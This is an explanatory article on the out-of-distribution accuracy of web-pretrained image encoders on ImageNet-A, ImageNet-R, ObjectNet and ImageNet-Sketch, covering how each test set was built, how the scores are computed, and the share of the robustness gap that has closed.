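# How far web-scale pretraining has closed the gap on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ObjectNet and ImageNet-Sketch

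## The test sets and how models are scored on them

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "goldfish" or "parachute". For about a decade, researchers trained and compared classifiers mostly on ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with roughly 1.2 million images for training and a separate 50,000 for validation. The usual score is top-1 accuracy, the share of test images for which the model's first choice matches the recorded label. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer et al., 2023) reports 77.21% on the validation set for ResNet-101, a standard convolutional network trained only on ImageNet.

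That figure holds for photographs from the same source as the training images. When test images differ systematically from training images, which is called distribution shift, accuracy falls, often sharply. The same network scores 39.81% on ImageNet-R (drawings, toys, sculptures and other renditions), 36.63% on ObjectNet (household objects in unusual positions), 27.58% on ImageNet-Sketch (black-and-white sketches) and 4.47% on ImageNet-A (photographs that a similar network got wrong). Models with web-scale pretraining, which uses hundreds of millions or billions of images from the web, usually with their captions, do much better on most of these sets. The reason is less clear. These models may be less sensitive to style, pose and background, or their training data may have contained pictures much like the test pictures, in which case little distribution shift remains. Any answer depends on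 how researchers assembled the four sets and how they compute the scores.

### What the four sets contain

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) note in *The Many Faces of Robustness* that ImageNet's collectors told annotators to gather "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc." The photos also tend to be clear close-ups that show objects against typical backgrounds and in few rotations. Each of the four test sets departs from some of these patterns. ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch contain only ImageNet classes. ObjectNet also has many other classes, which an ImageNet classifier cannot predict, so testers score these classifiers only on the classes that the two datasets share.

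| Test set | Images | ImageNet classes covered | Origin of the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 photographs | 200 | iNaturalist, Flickr, DuckDuckGo |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 renditions | 200 | mostly Flickr, plus line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch |
| ObjectNet | about 50,000 photographs, of which 18,574 count towards the score | 113 (of ObjectNet's own 313) | crowd workers' homes |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 sketches | 1,000 | Google Image search |

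To build ImageNet-A, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, collected photographs from sites where users label or tag their own pictures. They kept only those that a ResNet-50 misclassified, and graduate students then checked by hand that each picture was clear and showed a single class. They picked 200 classes among which any confusion would be egregious, like mistaking a Persian cat for a candle, rather than forgivable, like mistaking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier. They also excluded rare classes such as "snow leopard", things whose look has changed since 2012 such as "iPod", and groups of classes that appear in the same picture, such as "honeycomb", "bee" and "bee house". Ordinary classifiers usually reach 90% or more on ordinary ImageNet photographs of the 200 classes, so the difficulty of ImageNet-A comes from its particular photographs rather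 than its classes.

ImageNet-R also covers 200 classes, chosen for similar reasons and because enough renditions of them could be found. Renditions of strawberries, for example, are easier to find than renditions of radiators. Its creators searched Flickr for class names together with words such as "cartoon", "embroidery", "origami" and "tattoo". Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, picked out the pictures that showed the class, and graduate students then removed wrong labels and pictures with more than one label.

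Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-Sketch for *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, to test a training method that discourages a network from relying on small patches of texture. They searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by each of the 1,000 class names, limited the search to black and white, took 100 results per class and deleted the irrelevant ones by hand. If a class had fewer than 50 images left, they added flipped and rotated copies. They give the total as a round 50,000 images, while Mayilvahanan and colleagues count 50,889.

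ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch overlap. ImageNet-R includes the line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, except for mirrored duplicates, pitch-black images and a "pirate ship" class that Wang and colleagues had collected incorrectly. At about fifty drawings for each of 200 classes, these could make up a third of ImageNet-R before those exclusions. Improvement on both sets is therefore weaker evidence than improvement on two independent sets would be.

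Barbu, Mayo and colleagues built *ObjectNet* by paying people to take new photographs rather than searching for existing ones. Crowd workers photographed objects in their own homes with a mobile app, following instructions on which object to use, how to turn it, where to put it and where to stand. The researchers chose the rotation, background and viewpoint at random. They took this idea from experimental science, where controls are used to remove confounds. If chairs in the training data nearly always stand upright on a floor, a classifier can score well by relying on that pattern, but the pattern doesn't help it recognize a chair lying on a bed.

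Descriptions differ on how cluttered ObjectNet's pictures are. Barbu and colleagues call the objects largely centred and unoccluded, and in that respect easier than ImageNet's. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) describes scenes with multiple objects and more variation in occlusion than in ImageNet. Clutter affects the scoring because a photograph with several objects still has only one recorded label.

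Only 113 of ObjectNet's 313 classes have a counterpart in ImageNet, so a published "ObjectNet accuracy" normally covers the 18,574 photographs of those classes. According to *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), the classes average 164 photographs each but range from 55 to 284, so the largest class counts about five times as much toward top-1 accuracy as the smallest.

ObjectNet has no training set, and its licence forbids updating a model's parameters on its images. Every image has a red border one pixel wide, which testers remove just before use. Barbu and colleagues added the border so that anyone can search a training corpus for leaked copies, since large web datasets can include test images by accident. They cite a popular collection of bird photographs that was found to overlap with ImageNet. The other three sets have no such protection, and they need it more. ObjectNet's photographs were commissioned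 for the project, whereas the pictures in the other sets were already on public websites, so an ordinary web crawl can pick up the originals.

### From picture to label

In supervised classification, a network's encoder turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers), and a final layer converts the vector into one score per class. Training adjusts all the weights so that the network assigns high probability to the labelled classes of the training images. The list of classes is fixed in the network, so a classifier with 1,000 outputs can predict only the 1,000 classes on its list.

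A model pretrained on other data needs a way to predict ImageNet's classes. Linear probing freezes the encoder and trains only a new final layer on ImageNet's labelled photographs. Fine-tuning also trains the encoder, and it usually gives higher accuracy on ImageNet itself because more of the network can adapt. Both methods expose the model to ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs, with their close-ups and typical backgrounds, so its later score on a shifted test set reflects both ImageNet and the pretraining data.

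Contrastive image-text models avoid this step. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is the best-known example. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, and both produce vectors of the same length. Training proceeds on batches of $N$ images with their captions. Write $u_i$ for the vector of image $i$ and $v_i$ for the vector of its own caption, each scaled to length one, so that the product $u_i \cdot v_j$ is the cosine of the angle between them. The loss is

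$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\gamma}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{u_i\cdot v_j/\gamma}}+\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\gamma}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{u_j\cdot v_i/\gamma}}\right)$$

The left-hand fraction is the probability of matching image $i$ to its own caption among all the captions in the batch, and the right-hand one is the probability of matching caption $i$ to its own image. Training uses no list of classes and lowers $L$ by raising the cosine for true pairs and lowering it for mismatched ones. The model also learns the temperature $\gamma$, which sets how strongly a small difference in cosine affects the probabilities.

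The list comes in only at test time, which is what people mean by zero-shot classification. The tester writes each class name into a short template such as "a photo of a lighthouse" and runs it through the text encoder to get a vector $t_y$ for class $y$. For an image $x$ with image vector $f(x)$, and $K$ classes on the list, the rule as Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, state it is

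$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{\cos(f(x),\,t_y)/\gamma}}{\sum_{y'=1}^{K} e^{\cos(f(x),\,t_{y'})/\gamma}}$$

and the answer is the class with the highest probability, which is simply the class whose vector makes the smallest angle with the image's.

For example, a cartoon of a lighthouse might have cosines of 0.27, 0.25 and 0.22 (invented figures) with the names "lighthouse", "candle" and "church". Dividing these by a temperature of 0.01 gives 27, 25 and 22. Their exponentials are in the ratio 1 to 0.135 to 0.007, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 87.6%, 11.9% and 0.6%. The prediction is "lighthouse", although its cosine is only 0.02 higher than that of "candle".

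### Why scores from different tests do not line up

Now suppose the tester adds a fourth name, "obelisk", whose cosine with the cartoon is 0.28. The probability of "lighthouse" drops to 26%, "obelisk" gets 70%, and the answer is wrong. If the test set contains no obelisks, the tester may reasonably remove that name, and the same model, with the same image vector, then answers correctly.

Scoring ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R over 200 classes instead of 1,000 can raise a model's accuracy but cannot lower it, provided the true class stays on the list. A right answer among 1,000 classes is still right among any 200 that include it, and some wrong answers become right because the class the model preferred is no longer an option. Even random guessing improves, from 0.1% to 0.5%. The restriction is legitimate, but the ImageNet score used for comparison should be restricted in the same way. *The Impact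 of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) does this consistently, limiting predictions to the same 200 classes on both ImageNet-R and the matching part of the ImageNet validation set, called ImageNet-200.

The robustness gap is accuracy on ImageNet minus accuracy on the shifted set, over the same classes where possible. In the ImageNet-R paper, Hendrycks and colleagues report that ResNet-50 gets 92.1% on ImageNet-200 and 36.1% on ImageNet-R, a gap of 56.0 points. For the larger ResNet-152, the gap is 51.9 points. Using all 1,000 ImageNet classes as the baseline makes the gap smaller without any change in robustness, because the model has to distinguish more similar classes, such as terrier breeds. For example, ResNet-101 scores 39.81% on ImageNet-R, between the other two models, so one would expect its gap to fall between theirs too. Subtracting that score from its 1,000-class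 accuracy of 77.21% instead gives a gap of 37.4 points.

With CLIP, the mismatch in classes can even make the score higher on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet. Huang and colleagues report that one version of CLIP gets 66.72% zero-shot on ImageNet and 73.98% on ImageNet-R. The model may be good at recognising toys and cartoons, but these scores are not evidence that it recognises them better than photographs, because ImageNet-R has 200 easy classes and ImageNet has 1,000 of mixed difficulty.

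A smaller gap does not always mean a better model. Hendrycks and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 after adversarial training, which hardens a network against tiny worst-case changes to the pixels. Its gap on ImageNet-R was 43.5 points, compared with 56.0 for the plain network, but it was less accurate on both sets, scoring 74.9% on ImageNet-200 and 31.4% on ImageNet-R. The gap narrowed because accuracy fell further on ImageNet-200 than on ImageNet-R, so a reader needs both scores and not just their difference.

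Scores also depend on the procedure used at test time. Huang and colleagues compared more than twenty ways of adjusting CLIP's predictions using the unlabelled test images, all starting from the same weights. Plain zero-shot classification scored 47.87% on ImageNet-A. TPS, which learns a small correction to each class-name vector, scored 58.44%. ZERO, which changes no weights and takes a vote over altered views of the same image, scored 56.08%. BCA, which updates its estimates of the classes as test images arrive, gained eight points on ImageNet-A but lost ten on ImageNet-Sketch. None of these methods used additional pretraining data, yet differences this large would look like a real advance in a table comparing two models.

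"CLIP" refers to several models. The version in those comparisons, ViT-B/16, cuts each image into squares 16 pixels wide. OpenAI's ViT-B/32 uses squares twice as wide, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues report that it scores 63.38% on ImageNet, about three points below ViT-B/16, and 31.44% on ImageNet-A, about sixteen points below. Some of that difference may come from the wording of the class-name templates, which can vary between papers. It seems safest to compare models within one table, where one team ran them all the same way, and to treat comparisons across papers as rough.

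### LAION-400M

All four test sets use ImageNet as their reference point, so they may not be distribution shifts for models trained on other data. In 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues found that pretraining a large network on about a billion Instagram images before fine-tuning it on ImageNet raised its accuracy on ImageNet-R from 42.5% to 75.8%. They noted that Instagram is full of artistic renditions, but without access to the images they could not determine whether ImageNet-R was a distribution shift for this network. The same problem applies to CLIP, because OpenAI has not released CLIP's training images.

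LAION-400M let researchers study the question experimentally. It is a public collection of about 400 million image-caption pairs from the web, assembled by the non-profit LAION, which used OpenAI's CLIP to discard pairs whose image and caption did not match well. OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, trains on it. Researchers can search the collection for copies of test images, remove any images they suspect of inflating the scores, and retrain on the rest. Most experiments on where CLIP's robustness comes from do something similar.

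LAION-400M has limits as a stand-in for OpenAI's corpus. LAION distributes links, not images, and links break. Mayilvahanan and colleagues list the corpus at 413 million pairs but could obtain only 377 million images, so two teams that train on "LAION-400M" a few years apart do not use quite the same data. The dataset also differs from OpenAI's in ways that ImageNet accuracy does not reveal. With the same ViT-B/32 design, the model trained on LAION-400M gets 62.94% on ImageNet, within half a point of OpenAI's. On ImageNet-Sketch it is seven points better (49.39% against 42.32%), and on ImageNet-A it is almost ten points worse (21.64% against 31.44%). The two collections must differ in some way that affects performance on sketches and hard photographs, so a finding about one need not hold for the other.

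## Published accuracy from ResNet-50 to billion-parameter encoders

In 2021 OpenAI compared its largest CLIP model with a ResNet-101 that had the same ImageNet accuracy, about 76%. The comparison used seven datasets with natural distribution shifts, including ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ObjectNet and ImageNet-Sketch. On average, the ResNet-101 made five times as many mistakes on these datasets as on ImageNet. The zero-shot CLIP models reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the shifted datasets by up to 75%.

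Google followed with three contrastive models, ALIGN and BASIC in 2021 and CoCa, which also learns to write captions, in 2022. It kept scaling up supervised training as well, with ViT-G (1.8 billion parameters) and ViT-22B (21.7 billion). Both are vision transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of small squares. Google trained them on JFT, its in-house collection of three to four billion images with semi-automatic labels. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) introduced ViT-22B and published its scores next to those of the earlier models.

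The newer encoders date from 2025 and 2026. Google's SigLIP 2 is a contrastive model that scores each image-caption pair on its own instead of ranking it against the rest of the batch. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's PE-Core, which learned from 5.4 billion captioned images and then 22 million captioned videos. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) presents another Meta network, which learns from images without captions. In *IronViT*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller network to reproduce the outputs of three existing encoders, a procedure called distillation, and re-ran several 2025 models for comparison.

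| Model | Date | How it predicts ImageNet's classes | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet | ImageNet-Sketch | Scores from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2016 | trained on ImageNet | 92.1 (200 classes) | near 0 | 36.1 | – | – | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| ResNet-101 | 2016 | trained on ImageNet | 77.2 | 4.5 | 39.8 | 36.6 | 27.6 | Mayilvahanan and colleagues |
| CLIP, largest | 2021 | zero-shot | 76.2 | 77.2 | 88.9 | 72.3 | – | Djolonga and colleagues |
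| ALIGN | 2021 | zero-shot | 76.4 | 75.8 | 92.2 | 72.2 | – | Djolonga and colleagues |
| BASIC | 2021 | zero-shot | 85.7 | 85.6 | 95.7 | 78.9 or 82.3 | 76.1 | Djolonga and colleagues; Bolya and colleagues |
| CoCa | 2022 | zero-shot | 86.3 | 90.2 | 96.5 | 82.7 | 77.6 | Bolya and colleagues |
| ViT-22B with text encoder | 2023 | zero-shot | 85.9 | 90.1 | 96.0 | 87.6 | – | Djolonga and colleagues |
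| SigLIP 2, largest | 2025 | zero-shot | 85.0 | 90.5 | 96.6 | 88.0 | 77.4 | Bolya and colleagues |
| PE-Core G | April 2025 | zero-shot | 85.4 | 92.6 | 96.5 | 88.2 | 76.5 | Bolya and colleagues |
| DINOv3 ViT-L with text encoder | August 2025 | zero-shot | 82.3 | 85.4 | 93.0 | 80.5 | – | Siméoni and colleagues |
| IronViT-Softmax | September 2026 | zero-shot | 83.3 | 82.0 | 94.1 | – | 71.2 | Huang and colleagues |
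| ViT-G | 2022 | linear probe | 89.0 | 78.8 | 91.7 | 69.6 | – | Djolonga and colleagues |
| ViT-22B | 2023 | linear probe | 89.5 | 83.8 | 94.3 | 74.3 | – | Djolonga and colleagues |
| DINOv2 | 2023 | linear probe | 87.3 | 81.7 | 81.1 | 66.4 | 65.4 | Siméoni and colleagues |
| SigLIP 2, largest | 2025 | linear probe | 89.1 | 84.6 | 92.2 | 78.6 | 71.8 | Siméoni and colleagues |
| PE-Core G | April 2025 | linear probe | 89.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 80.2 | 71.9 | Siméoni and colleagues |
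| DINOv3 7B | August 2025 | linear probe | 88.4 | 86.9 | 91.1 | 79.0 | 71.3 | Siméoni and colleagues |
| ViT-G | 2022 | fine-tuned | 90.3 | 87.0 | 94.2 | 69.1 | – | Djolonga and colleagues |
| ViT-22B | 2023 | fine-tuned | 90.6 | 89.1 | 95.1 | 76.7 | – | Djolonga and colleagues |

A dash means that the source in the last column gives no figure. ResNet-50 scores near zero on ImageNet-A because of how the set was filtered. Djolonga and colleagues and Bolya and colleagues collected the figures for CLIP, ALIGN, BASIC and CoCa from other teams' work, and Bolya and colleagues ran SigLIP 2 themselves wherever its developers had not published a score. The two sources' figures for BASIC on ObjectNet differ by 3.4 points, which is larger than the zero-shot gap between PE-Core and SigLIP 2 on any of the four sets.

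Bolya and colleagues report an average ImageNet robustness of 86.6 for PE-Core. This is the mean of six scores, including those on ImageNet itself and ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs whose creators closely followed ImageNet's procedure. On the four shifted sets alone, the mean is about 88.5 for PE-Core, 88.1 for SigLIP 2 and 86.8 for CoCa. Three years of work after CoCa therefore added less than two points on average, though scores on some individual sets changed more.

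### The share of the ResNet gap that has closed

Take ResNet-101 as the starting point and write $a$ for its accuracy and $b$ for that of a newer model. The share of the robustness gap that the newer model has closed on a shifted set $S$ is

$$1-\frac{b_{\text{ImageNet}}-b_{S}}{a_{\text{ImageNet}}-a_{S}}$$

ImageNet-Sketch has the same 1,000 classes as ImageNet, so accuracies on the two sets are directly comparable. The gap between them is 49.6 points for ResNet-101, 8.9 for PE-Core and 7.6 for SigLIP 2. PE-Core has therefore closed 82% of ResNet-101's gap, and SigLIP 2 has closed 85%.

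The same calculation gives 110% for ImageNet-A and 130% for ImageNet-R. These figures exceed 100% because the two test sets cover only 200 classes each, while ImageNet covers 1,000. A fair calculation needs PE-Core's accuracy on ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes. Without that figure, we can still calculate a lower bound, because the accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

PE-Core's gap on ImageNet-A is at most 7.4 points. Ordinary classifiers usually reach 90% or more on ordinary photographs of these classes, so ResNet-101's gap is at least 85 points, and PE-Core has closed at least 91% of it. On ImageNet-R, the matched gap is 56.0 points for ResNet-50 and at most 3.5 for PE-Core, so at least 93% has been closed. The true percentages are probably higher, because these bounds assume that PE-Core classifies every ordinary photograph correctly, and no model does. If its accuracy on those photographs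 is around 96% or 97%, it has no measurable gap left on ImageNet-R.

The share of the gap closed on ObjectNet is less certain. PE-Core's gap there is at most 11.8 points, but ResNet-101's gap depends on its accuracy on ImageNet photographs of the 113 shared classes. If we estimate that accuracy with its 1,000-class figure of 77.2%, PE-Core has closed at least about 71% of ResNet-101's gap. If the right number is nearer 90%, PE-Core has closed at least about 78%.

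A cruder measure avoids the problem by ignoring ImageNet altogether and asking by how much the error rate on each set has fallen.

| Test set | ResNet-101 | PE-Core G, zero-shot | Share of gap closed | Fall in error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 4.5 | 92.6 | at least 91% | 92% |
| ImageNet-R | 39.8 | 96.5 | at least 93% | 94% |
| ObjectNet | 36.6 | 88.2 | roughly 71% or more | 81% |
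| ImageNet-Sketch | 27.6 | 76.5 | 82% | 68% |

ImageNet-Sketch looks worse on the second measure because PE-Core still misclassifies nearly one sketch in four. But it also misclassifies about one ordinary photograph in seven when choosing among the same 1,000 classes. Much of the difference between 96.5% on ImageNet-R and 76.5% on ImageNet-Sketch may therefore come from ImageNet-Sketch's longer list of classes, which includes many dog breeds. These two scores are not enough to conclude that models handle toys and paintings well but line drawings badly.

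Progress has also been uneven over time. CLIP raised ImageNet-A accuracy from 4.5% to 77.2%, CoCa reached 90.2% a year later, and PE-Core has added only 2.4 points since. ImageNet-R accuracy has not improved since CoCa, whose 96.5% left little room for gains. ImageNet-Sketch accuracy has also stalled, despite having more room to improve. BASIC scored 76.1% in 2021 and CoCa 77.6% in 2022, and no later model in the table does better. Wrong labels in the test set may account for part of the stall. ObjectNet accuracy has risen more since CoCa, from 82.7% to 88.2% with PE-Core.

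Researchers can also score zero-shot models on all 313 ObjectNet classes, which is harder. Bolya and colleagues report 79.0% for PE-Core and 78.1% for SigLIP 2 on the full set, about nine or ten points below the usual figures.

### One encoder, four ways of using it

Djolonga and colleagues tested ViT-22B in four ways, all starting from the same JFT pretraining. The simplest uses a fixed map to translate JFT's labels into ImageNet's, with no further training. The second is a linear probe, and the third is full fine-tuning. For the fourth, they froze the image encoder and trained a text encoder to match it on captioned web images, for a million steps of about 32,000 pairs each. The resulting model can classify images zero-shot, as CLIP does.

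| Use of ViT-22B | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label map only | 78.5 | 79.9 | 91.6 | 66.9 |
| Linear probe | 89.5 | 83.8 | 94.3 | 74.3 |
| Fine-tuning | 90.6 | 89.1 | 95.1 | 76.7 |
| Text encoder, zero-shot | 85.9 | 90.1 | 96.0 | 87.6 |

The choice of method changes the ObjectNet score by more than 20 points and the ImageNet-R score by four. Fine-tuning gives the best result on ImageNet, but the text encoder is best on all three shifted sets.

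A plausible reason is that a classifier fitted to ImageNet's photographs learns their usual poses and backgrounds along with the classes, and ObjectNet's creators chose poses and backgrounds at random. The comparison doesn't prove this, because training the text encoder used billions of additional image-caption pairs and the input images differed in size (224 pixels across for the probe, 288 for the text encoder, 560 for fine-tuning).

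OpenAI had found the same pattern with CLIP. Fitting a linear classifier to CLIP's features on ImageNet's training photographs raised ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points, to 85.4%, which OpenAI equated with roughly three years of progress. But accuracy fell on all four shifted sets. ImageNet-A lost the least (1.9 points), followed by ImageNet-Sketch (2.8) and ObjectNet (3.8), while ImageNet-R lost the most (4.7). OpenAI asked whether the ImageNet gain came mainly from exploiting spurious correlations, meaning patterns that hold in one collection of photographs but not elsewhere, and said it had no confident answer.

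PE-Core shows a similar pattern four years later. With a linear probe instead of zero-shot classification, its accuracy rises by 3.9 points on ImageNet but falls by 3.6 on ImageNet-A, 4.3 on ImageNet-R, 4.6 on ImageNet-Sketch and 8.0 on ObjectNet. Its gap on ImageNet-Sketch roughly doubles to 17.4 points, so it closes 65% of ResNet-101's gap instead of 82%. The shares calculated above therefore apply only to zero-shot use.

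Training on ImageNet can also improve accuracy on other test sets. Fine-tuning ViT-22B raised every score above the label-map result. But it added 12 points on ImageNet and only about 10 on ObjectNet, and Djolonga and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning lowers effective robustness, the accuracy on shifted images beyond what ImageNet accuracy would predict.

### What DINOv3 achieves without captions

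Captions may explain CLIP's results. People write "lighthouse" under photographs, cartoons and embroideries of lighthouses, so training a model to match images to text can encourage it to represent all three similarly. DINOv3 helps test this idea because its image encoder is trained without captions.

Its training uses no text or class labels. It relies on two versions of one network, a student and a teacher, where the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. Two large crops and eight small ones are taken from each image. The student learns to match its output for one crop to the teacher's output for other crops of the same image, so a lighthouse's lamp and the whole tower end up with similar vectors. The student also learns to predict the teacher's representations of patches that are hidden from the student. An extra term in the loss spreads the vectors out.

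With a linear probe, DINOv3 beats DINOv2 by only 1.1 points on ImageNet, but by 10.0 on ImageNet-R, 12.6 on ObjectNet, 5.9 on ImageNet-Sketch and 5.2 on ImageNet-A. It comes within about a point of PE-Core and SigLIP 2 on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. On ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, it is slightly behind PE-Core and ahead of SigLIP 2. So a model can learn features that carry over to drawings and unusual viewpoints without captions, at least when a classifier is then trained on ImageNet's labels.

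The cause of DINOv3's jump over DINOv2 is less clear, because the encoder grew from 1.1 billion parameters to 6.7 billion while the training data grew from roughly 145 million images to a curated 1.7 billion plus some smaller collections. Encoder size cannot be the whole explanation. Web-DINO, which also has seven billion parameters and uses no captions, was trained on web images without such curation. Siméoni and colleagues measured its accuracy at only 75.6% on ImageNet-R and 69.7% on ObjectNet, compared with 91.1% and 79.0% for DINOv3.

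They also tested the curation with shorter training runs on different selections from the same pool. Training on raw images gave 84.8% accuracy on ImageNet and 70.3% on ObjectNet. Using clustering to balance visual concepts raised these to 85.4% and 72.3%. Picking images that resembled existing research datasets helped more on ImageNet (86.7%) but hardly at all on ObjectNet (70.7%). The final mixture reached 87.2% and 72.8%. Curation therefore added about two and a half points on each set, a useful but small part of a 12.6-point gain.

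The training data also limit what can be learned from DINOv3 about distribution shift. DINOv3 used no captions, but its training images probably included many drawings. The pool consisted of about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts, and Hendrycks and colleagues had already noted that Instagram is full of artistic renditions. The researchers added several public datasets, including ImageNet, and one training batch in ten came from ImageNet alone.

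Pretraining with captions still seems to have some advantage in zero-shot use. Siméoni and colleagues attached a text encoder to a DINOv3 network of about 300 million parameters and compared it with contrastive models of the same size, with every image cut into the same number of patches. One of the contrastive models, PE-Core, scored 3.6 points higher on ImageNet-A, 2.2 on ImageNet-R and 4.2 on ObjectNet.

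### What else changes from row to row

That size-matched comparison includes OpenAI's CLIP, so it is one of the better measures of progress since 2021. CLIP scored 77.5% on ImageNet-A, 89.0% on ImageNet-R and 72.3% on ObjectNet. PE-Core at the same size scored 89.0%, 95.2% and 84.7%. Newer models are therefore better for reasons other than size, although PE-Core's smaller versions were also distilled from the two-billion-parameter one.

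Model size still matters a great deal, and more on the shifted sets than on ImageNet. The DINOv3 family is a good example because all its models learned from the same large teacher. Siméoni and colleagues report that, between the 21-million-parameter model and the 840-million-parameter one, accuracy rises from 87.0% to 90.3% on ImageNet-ReaL (ImageNet's validation photographs with corrected labels), from 60.4% to 90.0% on ImageNet-R, and from 50.9% to 78.6% on ObjectNet. The smaller model is close in size to a ResNet-50, which has about 25 million parameters, and despite the benefit of web-scale data it still gets about four in ten ImageNet-R images wrong. Headline scores for billion-parameter encoders are therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of models this small.

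A larger model does not always score higher. Bolya and colleagues report 83.6% on ObjectNet for the better version of EVA-CLIP, an 18-billion-parameter contrastive model trained on two billion image-caption pairs. The 300-million-parameter version of PE-Core gets 84.7%.

Image resolution can matter as much as the choice of model. Siméoni and colleagues tested two versions of ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network: one trained on the labels of ImageNet-22k, a larger edition of ImageNet, and one distilled from DINOv3. When they enlarged the test images from 256 to 512 pixels across, the label-trained version fell from 58.4% to 46.6% on ImageNet-R and from 55.0% to 47.7% on ObjectNet. The distilled version improved on both sets, and its lead on ObjectNet grew from 4.3 to 17.5 points. The zero-shot rows in the main table also differ in resolution, from 224 pixels for BASIC to 576 for CoCa.

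Training technique affects accuracy independently of data and computation. Bolya and colleagues started from a standard CLIP recipe and changed it one step at a time, keeping the same 2.3 billion image-caption pairs and the same total computation. They tracked ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy across their six test sets.

| Change to the recipe | ImageNet | Six-set average |
|---|---|---|
| Larger batches, more samples seen | +0.6 | +1.1 |
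| Different optimiser and higher learning rate | +0.4 | +0.7 |
| Final training stage at higher resolution | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| Different encoding of each square's position | +0.3 | +0.9 |
| Learned pooling of the squares' features | +0.3 | +0.9 |

Every step improved the six-set average more than it improved ImageNet accuracy, even though the average includes ImageNet. Heavier random cropping, colour changes and mirroring of the training images added 0.7 points to the average and 2.4 on ObjectNet. Later, for the largest model, extra training on captioned videos raised accuracy by 0.2 points on ImageNet, 1.1 on ObjectNet and 1.4 on ImageNet-A. Bolya and colleagues suggest that ImageNet accuracy depends more on data, while robustness can improve with technique. The steps support the claim about robustness but can't support the one about ImageNet accuracy, because the data did not change between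 steps.

For the models that do differ in training data, the scores don't separate its effect from that of other differences. SigLIP 2 used ten billion image-caption pairs and PE-Core used 5.4 billion, from different sources and with different filters. Bolya and colleagues suspect that JFT, which BASIC and CoCa also used, was tuned for ImageNet, but outsiders cannot inspect it. The scores also don't indicate whether any of these datasets contained copies of the test images.

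Scores also depend on the wording of the prompts and the class names used in them. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) uses "This is a photo of a", followed by the class name, for ImageNet, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, but "This is an artistic rendering of" for ImageNet-R and "This is a sketch of a" for ImageNet-Sketch. Changing the prompt is sensible if the aim is the best score, but it gives the model information about the type of shift that an ordinary classifier doesn't get. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025) notes that the standard test uses a list of class names that OpenAI introduced because it gives higher accuracy than ImageNet's original names. OpenAI also raised CLIP's accuracy on ObjectNet by 2.3 points just by using the class names chosen by ObjectNet's creators.

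Running all models under one protocol removes some of these differences. Huang and colleagues did this in September 2026 for encoders of 300 to 420 million parameters. They measured 90.2% on ImageNet-A for the mid-sized version of PE-Core, while Bolya and colleagues had reported 89.0%. The published weights were the same, so the testing procedure alone seems to have changed accuracy by about one percentage point, which is half of PE-Core's lead over SigLIP 2 on ImageNet-A in the main table.

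| Encoder, zero-shot | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PE-Core L | 83.6 | 90.2 | 95.3 | 73.5 |
| SigLIP 2, 400 million parameters | 83.8 | 85.6 | 95.8 | 76.0 |
| C-RADIOv4 | 81.1 | 80.9 | 94.6 | 68.9 |
| IronViT-Softmax | 83.3 | 82.0 | 94.1 | 71.2 |

Like IronViT, C-RADIOv4 is distilled from several other encoders. IronViT's three teachers were the largest PE-Core, a DINOv3 network and the vision encoder of Qwen3-VL-8B, a general multimodal chat model. The Qwen encoder is a weak ImageNet classifier by current standards. A linear probe on it gets 78.3%, compared with 86.8% for the PE-Core teacher. It cannot be tested zero-shot because it has no matching text encoder.

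PE-Core L, SigLIP 2 and IronViT-Softmax are within about half a point on ImageNet and less than two points apart on ImageNet-R. On ImageNet-A they are spread over eight points, and on ImageNet-Sketch the order changes, with SigLIP 2 ahead of PE-Core by 2.5 points. Huang and colleagues suggest that IronViT's zero-shot results are weaker partly because it learned to imitate PE-Core's image vectors without training alongside PE-Core's text encoder, so small errors in the imitation may disturb the match between images and class names.

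## Comparing whole families of models at equal ImageNet accuracy

A model can do better on sketches simply because it is a better classifier. PE-Core beats ResNet-101 by 49 points on ImageNet-Sketch, but also by eight points on ImageNet's photographs, and some of the improvement on sketches would have come with that. To separate this effect from any further gain on sketches, researchers compare models with the same ImageNet accuracy.

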